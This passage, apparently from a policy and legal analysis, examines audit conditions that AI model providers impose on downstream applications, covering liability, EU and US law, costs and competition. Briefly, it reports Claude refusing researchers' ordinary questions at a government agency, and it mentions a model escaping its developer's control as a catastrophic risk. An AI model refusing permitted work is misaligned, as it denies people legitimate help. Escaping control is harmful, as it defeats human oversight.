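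A company without a copyright might try to get the same control through a contract, but federal copyright law can override, or preempt, the contract. The lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service, and a federal appeals court held that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2024 a judge in California rejected a similar claim by X against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the site. Other courts are more willing to enforce such contracts.

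Preemption mainly threatens terms that control copying, such as a ban on using a model's outputs to train a competitor. An audit condition requires the developer to let someone examine its product, which is quite different from a right to stop copying. Henderson and Lemley think terms on responsible use have a better chance of surviving, and suggest courts might treat a ban on unauthorised professional advice as protecting public safety. An audit of a debt-advice chatbot has a similar purpose. The argument would be weaker if the provider used audits to hold back applications that competed with its own.

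Two of their other doubts do affect live access. First, a company's right to refuse a customer doesn't mean it can impose any condition it likes on the customers it accepts, and competition law may forbid some conditions. Second, contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so a provider needs flow-down terms to reach developers who buy through a reseller.

A legislature could remove some of this uncertainty by supporting audit conditions in law, as California has done for a different licence condition. Its AI Transparency Act makes certain providers require, by contract, that licensees keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

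### Whether an audit condition makes the provider liable

American law doesn't generally require a company to protect strangers from someone else's product, but a company that volunteers to protect them may have to do it carefully. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking, and many courts follow the version in section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law.

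Suppose the debt-advice company opens its chatbot to Americans after it passes the audit. Late one Sunday, a client writes that he can't go on. The chatbot keeps discussing repayment plans, no adviser answers, and he injures himself. To hold the provider liable for negligent undertaking, he would have to establish four things:

1. The provider undertook a service for the company, and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect clients.
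2. The provider performed the service carelessly.
3. The carelessness increased the risk, or the provider had taken over a duty that the company owed its clients, or the company or the client relied on the service.
4. The client suffered physical harm as a result.

#### Did the provider undertake anything?

A contractual right to inspect is usually not enough to count as an undertaking. Workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers sued Walmart over their working conditions, relying partly on contracts that set labour standards and let Walmart inspect the factories. In Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores (2009), an appeals court applying California law found that reserving the right to inspect did not give Walmart a duty to do so.

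The result could differ if the defendant carries out inspections. In Nelson v. Union Wire Rope (1964), a hoist fell at a building site and killed or injured several workers. The Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, upheld the liability of an insurer that had inspected the site for safety free of charge. An independent auditor of the chatbot would resemble the insurer. The model provider falls between the two cases, since it doesn't inspect the chatbot but does decide whether the audit report is good enough to allow public access.

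This gives providers a reason to choose the scheme that would probably protect clients less. A provider that reads every report and approves every launch takes on more legal risk than one that only holds a right to audit on demand, which it may never use.

#### Was the provider careless?

A missed fault doesn't prove carelessness, because even 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand. The client would have a stronger case if nobody had tested the handover on a Sunday, or if the provider had approved an auditor who knew nothing about people in crisis. His case would be much stronger if the audit report had described the fault and the provider had opened public access anyway.

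The client might sue a careless auditor. The provider wouldn't automatically be liable as well, because American law generally doesn't hold a company responsible for an independent contractor's carelessness, though there are exceptions.

#### Did the audit change the client's position?

An audit that overlooks a fault usually leaves the client no worse off than no audit would have. The client could still win if the company had relied on the audit, for example by cancelling its own tests of the crisis handover because it expected the auditor to do them. He might also win by showing that he chose the chatbot because of a public notice that it had passed the audit.

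The provider is less likely to have taken over the company's duty to its clients if the contract says that the company remains responsible for the chatbot. Such a clause wouldn't help much if the provider had in practice decided how the chatbot should respond to a crisis.

#### Did it cause physical harm?

The client's injury counts as physical harm. He would still have to prove that a working handover would probably have prevented it, and courts have often been reluctant to blame one person for another's self-harm.

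Section 324A wouldn't cover a client whose only harm was losing $2,000 on a payday loan. That client would need another claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, which generally requires reliance on false information. English law also limits such claims. In Caparo v Dickman (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's financial auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts when buying shares. A chatbot's auditor might likewise argue that it owed clients no duty, although a public notice meant to reassure them would weaken that argument.

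On these facts, a provider that required a competent audit and acted on the result would have a good defence. The client would have a better case against the company, because it runs the chatbot and owes its clients a more direct duty.

### Knowledge of a fault, and the risk of not knowing

An audit report can still make the provider's legal position worse. Before the audit, the provider might plausibly say it had no reason to expect the chatbot to mishandle a crisis. Once it has a report describing the fault, it knows about the danger and can stop it. In an American lawsuit, the client's lawyers could probably obtain the report and ask why the provider did nothing for six weeks. A jury might also award punitive damages if it thought the provider had knowingly disregarded the danger.

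Companies sometimes commission sensitive investigations through their lawyers to keep the findings confidential. A company that did this for an audit required by a model provider would normally lose that protection by sending the provider the report.

A provider can't avoid liability just by declining to audit its customers' applications, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known as well as what the defendant knew. A provider that monitors API traffic and receives complaints already has some evidence about those applications. If it strongly suspects a problem and deliberately avoids confirming it, a court may treat it as if it knew.

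The fact that few other companies order audits is not a complete defence either. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), barges sank in a storm off the American coast after the crews of the tugs towing them missed weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Most other tugs apparently had none either. The court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

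Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later expressed the underlying idea as an inequality. Someone who owes a duty of care should take a precaution if

B < P·L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. The rule given earlier for deciding when an audit is worth its cost is a more detailed version of this test. In the invented example there, the audit was clearly worthwhile if a serious fault could cause a loss of $5 million, and a jury could reasonably find a company careless if it had done this calculation and skipped the audit. With a possible loss of $1 million, the audit cost more than it was worth, and skipping it would be easier to defend.

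The company could use the audit in its defence to show that it had looked for faults and corrected them. This defence would be much weaker if the company had replaced the model since the audit. On balance, the legal effect of knowing about faults is a reason to order audits only if someone has the authority and staff to act on the findings quickly.

### California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315

A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), addresses what some audits prove. If someone alleges that an AI system or model caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Passing such an audit therefore gives the debt-advice company evidence of care but doesn't protect it from being sued. An audit against a provider's private criteria wouldn't automatically get this recognition, although a court might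 still admit it as evidence.

The verification organisations that SB 813 creates could examine downstream applications, but the law states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating these organisations. They may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on what they find. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the organisations would have certified AI models or applications under an earlier version of the bill, but the final law includes no such certificate.

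Illinois requires audits, but only of the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable models available. The state's law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor evaluates the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

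SB 315 does not cover the debt-advice company, and a chatbot that recommends payday loans is far less dangerous than the risks the law addresses. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audited safety plans concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties or escapes its developer's control.

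The law could still affect smaller companies indirectly. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the new disclosures and audits will change contracts with AI suppliers. An application auditor could read the published report on the underlying model's developer, but would still have to test the debt advice.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that place AI systems on its market, so the British company would have to comply if it served clients in Ireland. Under the Act, OpenAI would be the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and the debt-advice company would be the "provider" of an AI system built on it.

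#### What the model provider must hand over

The model provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, this information must cover the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of systems that can use it and the acceptable use policies that apply. This duty does not require the provider to examine the chatbot, but an application auditor needs the same information to check whether the chatbot is a suitable use of the model.

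The debt-advice company might also retrain the model on its own conversations. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that only some modifications make a company the provider of a new model. For smaller changes, neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the modified model complies. An audit condition could partly fill this gap by requiring the company to document the change and have it tested.

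#### When another company takes over the duties

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. Giving general debt advice probably doesn't make the chatbot high-risk, but assessing people's creditworthiness normally would. If a lender licenses the chatbot and uses its conversations to decide who gets a loan, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 because it has changed the system's purpose. A company can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or selling one under its own name.

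Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original company must then give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant access for testing where relevant. An audit report would already contain much of this information. The company has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

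The supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. The supplier could put its audit terms in the same agreement but couldn't use them to withhold help that the Act requires.

In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on these responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification.

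#### Which systems need an outside assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in most of the listed high-risk fields assess their own systems. Only some must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| System | High-risk rules apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-advice chatbot that doesn't assess creditworthiness | Probably never | Nobody, under these rules |
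| Tool that assesses people's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 | The company that provides it |
| High-risk biometric system, such as remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 | The company or a notified body if the company has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own rules require, which may be a notified body |

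The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed fields after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Until it does, a model provider that demanded an independent audit of a credit-scoring tool would exceed the Act's requirements.

The dates also exclude many existing products. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, most of the high-risk rules will apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An audit condition could take effect earlier and cover products not subject to those rules.

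### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The basic claim therefore doesn't depend on whether the provider knew about the defect.

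An Irish client of an unsafe chatbot could claim for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, but not for financial loss alone. The model's provider might also be liable if the model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective. The provider would have a defence if the defect came from the company's design of the chatbot, such as a broken handover to advisers.

It is less clear whether bad advice makes software defective, and courts will have to decide. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a severe reaction. The EU's highest court held in Krone (2021) that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also says that information is not a product. The debt-advice company could argue that its chatbot's answers are information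 too. The client would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, especially if a crisis safeguard failed to switch on.

A passed audit is not a defence to a claim under the directive, but it could help show that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The audit may also help the client. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, possibly including the audit report, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

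### When an auditor reads clients' conversations

A client who describes debts, a divorce and a stay in hospital has given the chatbot sensitive data. Under British and EU data protection law, the company needs a legal basis to show these conversations to an auditor. It can't claim a legal obligation to do so, because its promise to the model provider is a private contract. It would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in checking that the chatbot is safe, and would have to weigh that interest against the clients' privacy.

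Health details need an additional justification, such as the client's explicit consent. But if the auditor reads only the conversations of clients who consent, the sample may leave out those in the worst trouble. Removing names helps, but the conversations usually remain personal data because someone could recognise a client from other details. The company should tell clients about the audits in its privacy notice, assess the risks beforehand and let the auditor read the logs on the company's own systems, so that no copies leave them.

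The auditor may also want data on ethnicity or disability to test for discrimination. The Omnibus lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as invented profiles, wouldn't work. However, it forbids companies to transfer the data to other parties or give other parties access to it. This could exclude an outside auditor, though it is uncertain whether someone working under the company's instructions counts as another party. To be safe, the company could run tests designed by the auditor and hand over only the totals. The auditor would then need another way to check that the company ran the tests honestly.

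The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can still meet that requirement if it shows its chatbot's instructions to an auditor that has promised confidentiality, but publishing them in the audit report would end the protection. The auditor may also learn secrets about the language model, so it owes confidentiality to the model's provider as well as to the company.

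The law sometimes protects auditors who disclose confidential information. EU trade secrets law protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest, and US federal law protects people who confidentially report suspected violations of the law to the authorities. Neither clearly covers disclosures about a chatbot that is dangerous but legal, so the auditor would still need to rely on the contract's exception for urgent dangers.

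## Costs, competition and the power to refuse access

An auditor does much the same work whether an application has a hundred users or a hundred thousand, so an audit condition costs small developers a much larger share of their revenue. The table compares two hypothetical developers that each need a $15,000 audit every year. It assumes that each developer spends a fifth of its revenue on API fees and that the provider keeps half of those fees as gross profit.

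| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| API spending per year | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Audit as a share of API spending | 750% | 0.75% |
| Revenue per year | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 150% | 0.15% |
| Time the provider needs to earn the price of the audit from this customer | 15 years | 5 to 6 days |

The large developer would hardly notice the fee. The audit would cost the small one more than it earns in a year, so it would have to find outside money, narrow its product until it needed no audit, move to another model or close. Large developers would then face fewer new competitors, which gives them a reason to welcome audits and even ask for expensive ones.

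Perhaps some products should shut down. If a company can't afford to check whether its chatbot will cause clients to lose their homes, it stays in business by leaving that risk to them. But API spending is a poor measure of an application's value. A charity that gives free debt advice might spend $2,000 a year on the API and earn nothing, yet help people no commercial service will take on.

### Ways to share the cost

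A provider could pay for small developers' first audits as an investment in future customers. If 400 developers like the small one need audits, this would cost the provider $6 million. If four of them grew as big as the large developer, they would together bring in $4 million of gross profit a year, and the provider would recover its money in 18 months. But a provider with this motive will pick start-ups that might grow, so charities would need grants from governments or foundations.

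Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their API spending. If the 400 small developers shared a fund with 100 large ones, the 500 audits would cost $7.5 million. Together the developers spend $200.8 million on the API, so the fund would need about 3.7% of that spending. A small developer would pay $75 and a large one about $74,700, which is five times the price of its own audit. A large developer might therefore leave for a provider without a levy. Charging every developer on the API would lower the rate, but then a company that extracts musicians' names from comments would help pay for audits of debt-advice chatbots. The fund should also cover only a standard audit, because otherwise developers would have no reason to keep their products simple enough to audit cheaply.

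Sharing evidence reduces the total cost of audits rather than shifting it to someone else. If twenty debt-advice services buy the same crisis safeguard from one supplier, an auditor can test it once and then check only how each service has installed it. A developer can also show one report to several customers. The housing charity that wanted its own audit of the chatbot could rely on the provider's audit if the contract lets it see the report.

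Providers could also accept each other's audits. Suppose $6,000 of the $15,000 cost of an audit goes on checking things that don't depend on the model, such as licences, monitoring and the human advisers, and $9,000 goes on testing the chatbot's answers. For a product that runs on three providers' models, separate audits cost $45,000. With shared audits, the developer pays the $6,000 once and $9,000 for each model, or $33,000. The auditor still has to test each model, because the same instructions may produce sound advice with one and dangerous advice with another.

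### What a provider risks by acting alone

If only one provider requires audits, each developer can compare the cost of an audit with the cost of switching providers. A small developer that could move its chatbot to a rival's model for $8,000 would save $7,000 in the first year and $15,000 each year after. A large developer might need to spend $500,000 to switch, so it would probably stay unless the audit delayed an important launch.

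In the example above, losing all 400 small developers would cost the provider only 0.4% of its revenue from the 500 developers. But if four of the 400 would have grown large, the provider would also lose $8 million a year in future revenue, ten times what all 400 were paying.

The possible gains are in enterprise sales, insurance and reputation, and the evidence for all of them is thin. A bank choosing between two debt-advice tools may prefer the one with an independent report, because its own staff would otherwise have to do the checks. That helps the developer, but the provider gains only if buyers start asking for products built on its model, and no provider has published sales figures that would show this.

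Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly. It assesses each tool before insuring it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A developer facing such an exclusion has more reason to get an audit if the audit helps it find cover. A discount on premiums alone would rarely pay for the audit. With a 20% discount, a developer would need a premium of $75,000 a year to recover the cost of a $15,000 audit in one year.

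Audits could help or hurt a provider's reputation, since an audited chatbot that harms someone may embarrass the provider more than an unaudited one. The closest evidence is from 2026, when Anthropic lost its US military contracts after refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports Anthropic's estimate that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has assessed. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq that November. A provider can evidently survive losing a large customer over its terms, but the listing doesn't show whether those terms attracted investors or put some off.

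### Providers that compete with their customers

A debt-advice company would have more reason to distrust its model provider's audit condition if the provider were about to launch a competing service. The provider could then profit from a slow audit or a harsh reading of the report. This conflict of interest already exists in coding tools, where OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, and both also supply models to competing products. Two of those products have faced losing access, though neither dispute involved an audit.

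#### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was planning to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power, which it wanted to save for lasting customers.

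*Access Revoked*, from the newsletter AI Central, instead attributes the cut to Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. That doesn't match Kaplan's explanation, and the ban fits a later case better. According to AI Central, two months after the cut, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access because OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude.

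#### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. The company already owned the AI company xAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Codex, Claude Code and others. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also felt more accountable for how customers would use its next model, Astra. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

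The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the companies were still talking. Anthropic promised the same day to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, so a rival was ready to replace OpenAI.

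The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive tool and strengthened OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's stated concern and its commercial interest were both reasons to cut Cursor off, so an outsider couldn't tell how much each had mattered.

OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended Cursor's access in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has explained neither the protections nor its change of mind. An independent audit of how Cursor handled OpenAI's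 outputs could have given OpenAI a finding to support its decision and shown Cursor what to correct.

### What competition law forbids

A provider that acts alone faces little risk under competition law unless it has great market power. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies only to dominant companies. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to companies that have a monopoly or are close to gaining one. Several companies sell strong language models, so most providers probably don't dominate the overall market for model access. But a regulator might define a narrower market, such as models for advanced security research.

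#### Refusal to supply

In Bronner (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's highest court held that the rival would have to share the network only if it was indispensable to the smaller publisher, the refusal was likely to eliminate all its competition with the rival, and the rival had no objective justification for refusing.

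The court relaxed this test in 2025 for platforms built for outsiders to use. Google had kept an app for finding electric-car chargers off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that such a refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform, but that a risk to the platform's security or integrity could justify it. An API open to outside developers is more like Android Auto than like a newspaper's delivery network. A dominant provider that cut off the debt-advice chatbot would therefore want evidence of a real danger, such as an auditor's finding.

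American law gives suppliers more freedom. The Supreme Court confirmed in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that companies may generally choose whom they deal with. In 2023 an appeals court rejected a group of states' challenge to Facebook's former ban on apps that duplicated its core products. Cutting off an existing developer is riskier than turning away a new one, because a supplier can be liable if it ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the owner of three of a resort's four ski areas stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and lost the resulting antitrust suit.

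#### Discriminatory terms and self-preferencing

Article 102 also forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently if this puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. A dominant provider might break this rule if it audited one debt-advice company but exempted a similar competitor that spent more on the API. It could still exempt a spelling tool, because the risks differ.

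Self-preferencing means favouring one's own products over competitors' products. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for giving its own shopping service better placement in search results. A dominant provider could face a similar complaint if its own debt-advice service skipped the audit that its competitors had to pass.

The United States has no general ban on price discrimination or self-preferencing. Its main federal law on price discrimination, the Robinson-Patman Act, covers only goods, so it probably wouldn't apply to API access. A developer complaining of self-preferencing would normally have to prove monopolisation.

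#### When providers agree on a standard

Providers take a larger legal risk if they agree to refuse the same developers, because the law on agreements between competitors can apply even if none of them is dominant. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval, and that utilities wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. The manufacturer also alleged that the association's tests weren't objective and that competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that such a scheme, if proved, would be an illegal boycott. Model providers could face the same accusation if they helped write an audit standard, sold competing applications and all cut off anyone who failed.

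American courts now judge many industry standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They may be stricter when the group that sets the standard controls something its competitors need.

The EU has dealt with a similar scheme, in which a Dutch body that certified crane-hire firms forbade its members to hire cranes from uncertified ones. The body defended the ban on safety grounds, but in 1997 an EU court upheld the European Commission's decision against it, partly because the scheme didn't accept equivalent guarantees from elsewhere. The Commission's 2023 guidelines generally accept a standard if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and the standard is available to everyone on fair terms. A pact among providers to cut off every unaudited application would make compliance compulsory, so they would have to justify the pact on its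 own merits.

Several safeguards lower these risks:

- The provider publishes its criteria and gives each developer written reasons for a refusal.
- The same auditors apply the same criteria to the provider's own competing products.
- Staff who build competing products can't see developers' audit reports.
- Developers, consumer groups and outside experts help write any shared standard, and providers accept other audits that give equivalent assurance.
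- The standards body reports only what auditors found. Each provider decides for itself whom to supply, and providers don't discuss prices or particular customers with one another.

### An industry body funded by providers

The same legal limits apply to the industry body that Mökander and colleagues want like-minded providers to create and fund. The researchers expect AI companies, policymakers and civil rights groups to negotiate the wider auditing system gradually.

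Besides assigning auditors and having their work checked, such a body could collect the levy and persuade its members to accept a single report on each application. Auditing 500 applications would cost $7.5 million, and fully repeating a fifth of the audits would add $1.5 million. If the members together earned $9 billion a year from their APIs, a levy of only 0.1% would cover the total.

An auditing body funded by its member providers would be open to pressure, since a member that contributed half the budget could threaten to leave if auditors kept tracing faults to its model. Providers that stayed out would attract developers who wanted to avoid audits, and might still benefit if the members' audits made the public trust AI products more. Limiting membership to "like-minded" providers would be unwise, because an excluded rival could accuse the founders of anticompetitive conduct.

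The body would be more independent if members committed funding for five years, outsiders held most of the board seats and no member could see reports on another member's customers. With those protections, it would be worth setting up. But it should not decide who loses access, because its members would then in effect be refusing customers together.

### Whether structured access concentrates power

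A provider that can demand an audit, interpret the report and cut off the developer has considerable power over other people's businesses. Critics might not trust AI companies to make these decisions, because the companies sell AI services and may not be accountable to anyone. Shevlane replies that outsiders can set the rules. Governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and they or independent civil society bodies could similarly decide which AI capabilities a provider may offer, in what form and to whom. He also suggests a central platform that would host many companies' models and employ experts to make consistent decisions about access.

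Shevlane also distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI: letting many people use it, and letting them decide together how companies design and deploy it. Open release helps with the first but can undermine the second, because nobody can enforce a collective decision once people have their own copies of a model. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it but gains no power over how others use it. The debt-advice company could run an open-weight model however it liked, but its clients would have no more say over the chatbot than before.

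He also doesn't expect open release to benefit mainly people with little power. When handcuffs become widely available, police officers benefit most because the law lets them make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using AI surveillance software on the boss. Structured access might even restrain the powerful if a provider refused to serve a government that wanted to use AI for political repression.

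Shevlane shows that structured access doesn't have to concentrate power, but his solution depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. At present the provider usually writes the rules, applies them and hears any appeals. A central platform would take some of that power from providers, but it could be just as unaccountable unless developers and the public had a say in running it.

He also undervalues the freedom that comes with a copy of the model. A copy gives the debt-advice company no power over anyone else, but it stops competitors from switching off the chatbot. A contract that barred the provider from ending access without cause before the next audit would give the company a little of the same security.

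### Customers strong enough to refuse

A few customers are more powerful than the provider. In 2026 Anthropic disagreed with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, over restrictions on use, not audits. Anthropic allowed the department many uses that it forbade to ordinary customers, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model.

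In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic still refused. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

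#### Two courts, two results

On 27 August a federal court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, though the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation under the other law, FASCSA. The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also held that the law covers even suppliers that have no hostile intent. The dissenting judge disagreed on that point, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

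The courts also seem to have interpreted one incident differently. The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and accepted the department's fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The California court had described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It noted that the agency was using the general commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

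In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

#### What this means for an audit condition

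OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. It says that, in addition to having contractual protections, it keeps full discretion over its safety systems, serves the models from the cloud and has security-cleared staff involved. If this is right, OpenAI has technical ways to enforce its limits that Anthropic lacked.

A provider's power to suspend access over a missed audit might trouble a military customer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reads the ruling as covering a supplier that might deny or limit functions the government considers operationally necessary, and a provider with that power might fit the description. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises concerns about how far the reasoning extends, and asks whether a cloud company could become a supply chain risk by threatening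 to cut off a government that hadn't paid its bills.

The government's concern is reasonable in an emergency, because no provider should be able to switch off a tool during a rescue over an audit report that is a week late. The parties could complete the audit before deployment and give authority to order corrections to an inspector outside the unit that uses the tool. The provider would keep the right to withhold future models but could not interrupt an operation.

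A developer that spends $2 million a year can threaten to leave a provider, even though commercial customers can't declare the provider a security risk. If the provider quietly waived the audit for that developer but enforced it against one that spends $2,000, it would leave more people exposed to faults and give the larger company another advantage. The provider should publish any exemption, give its reasons and require some other independent check.
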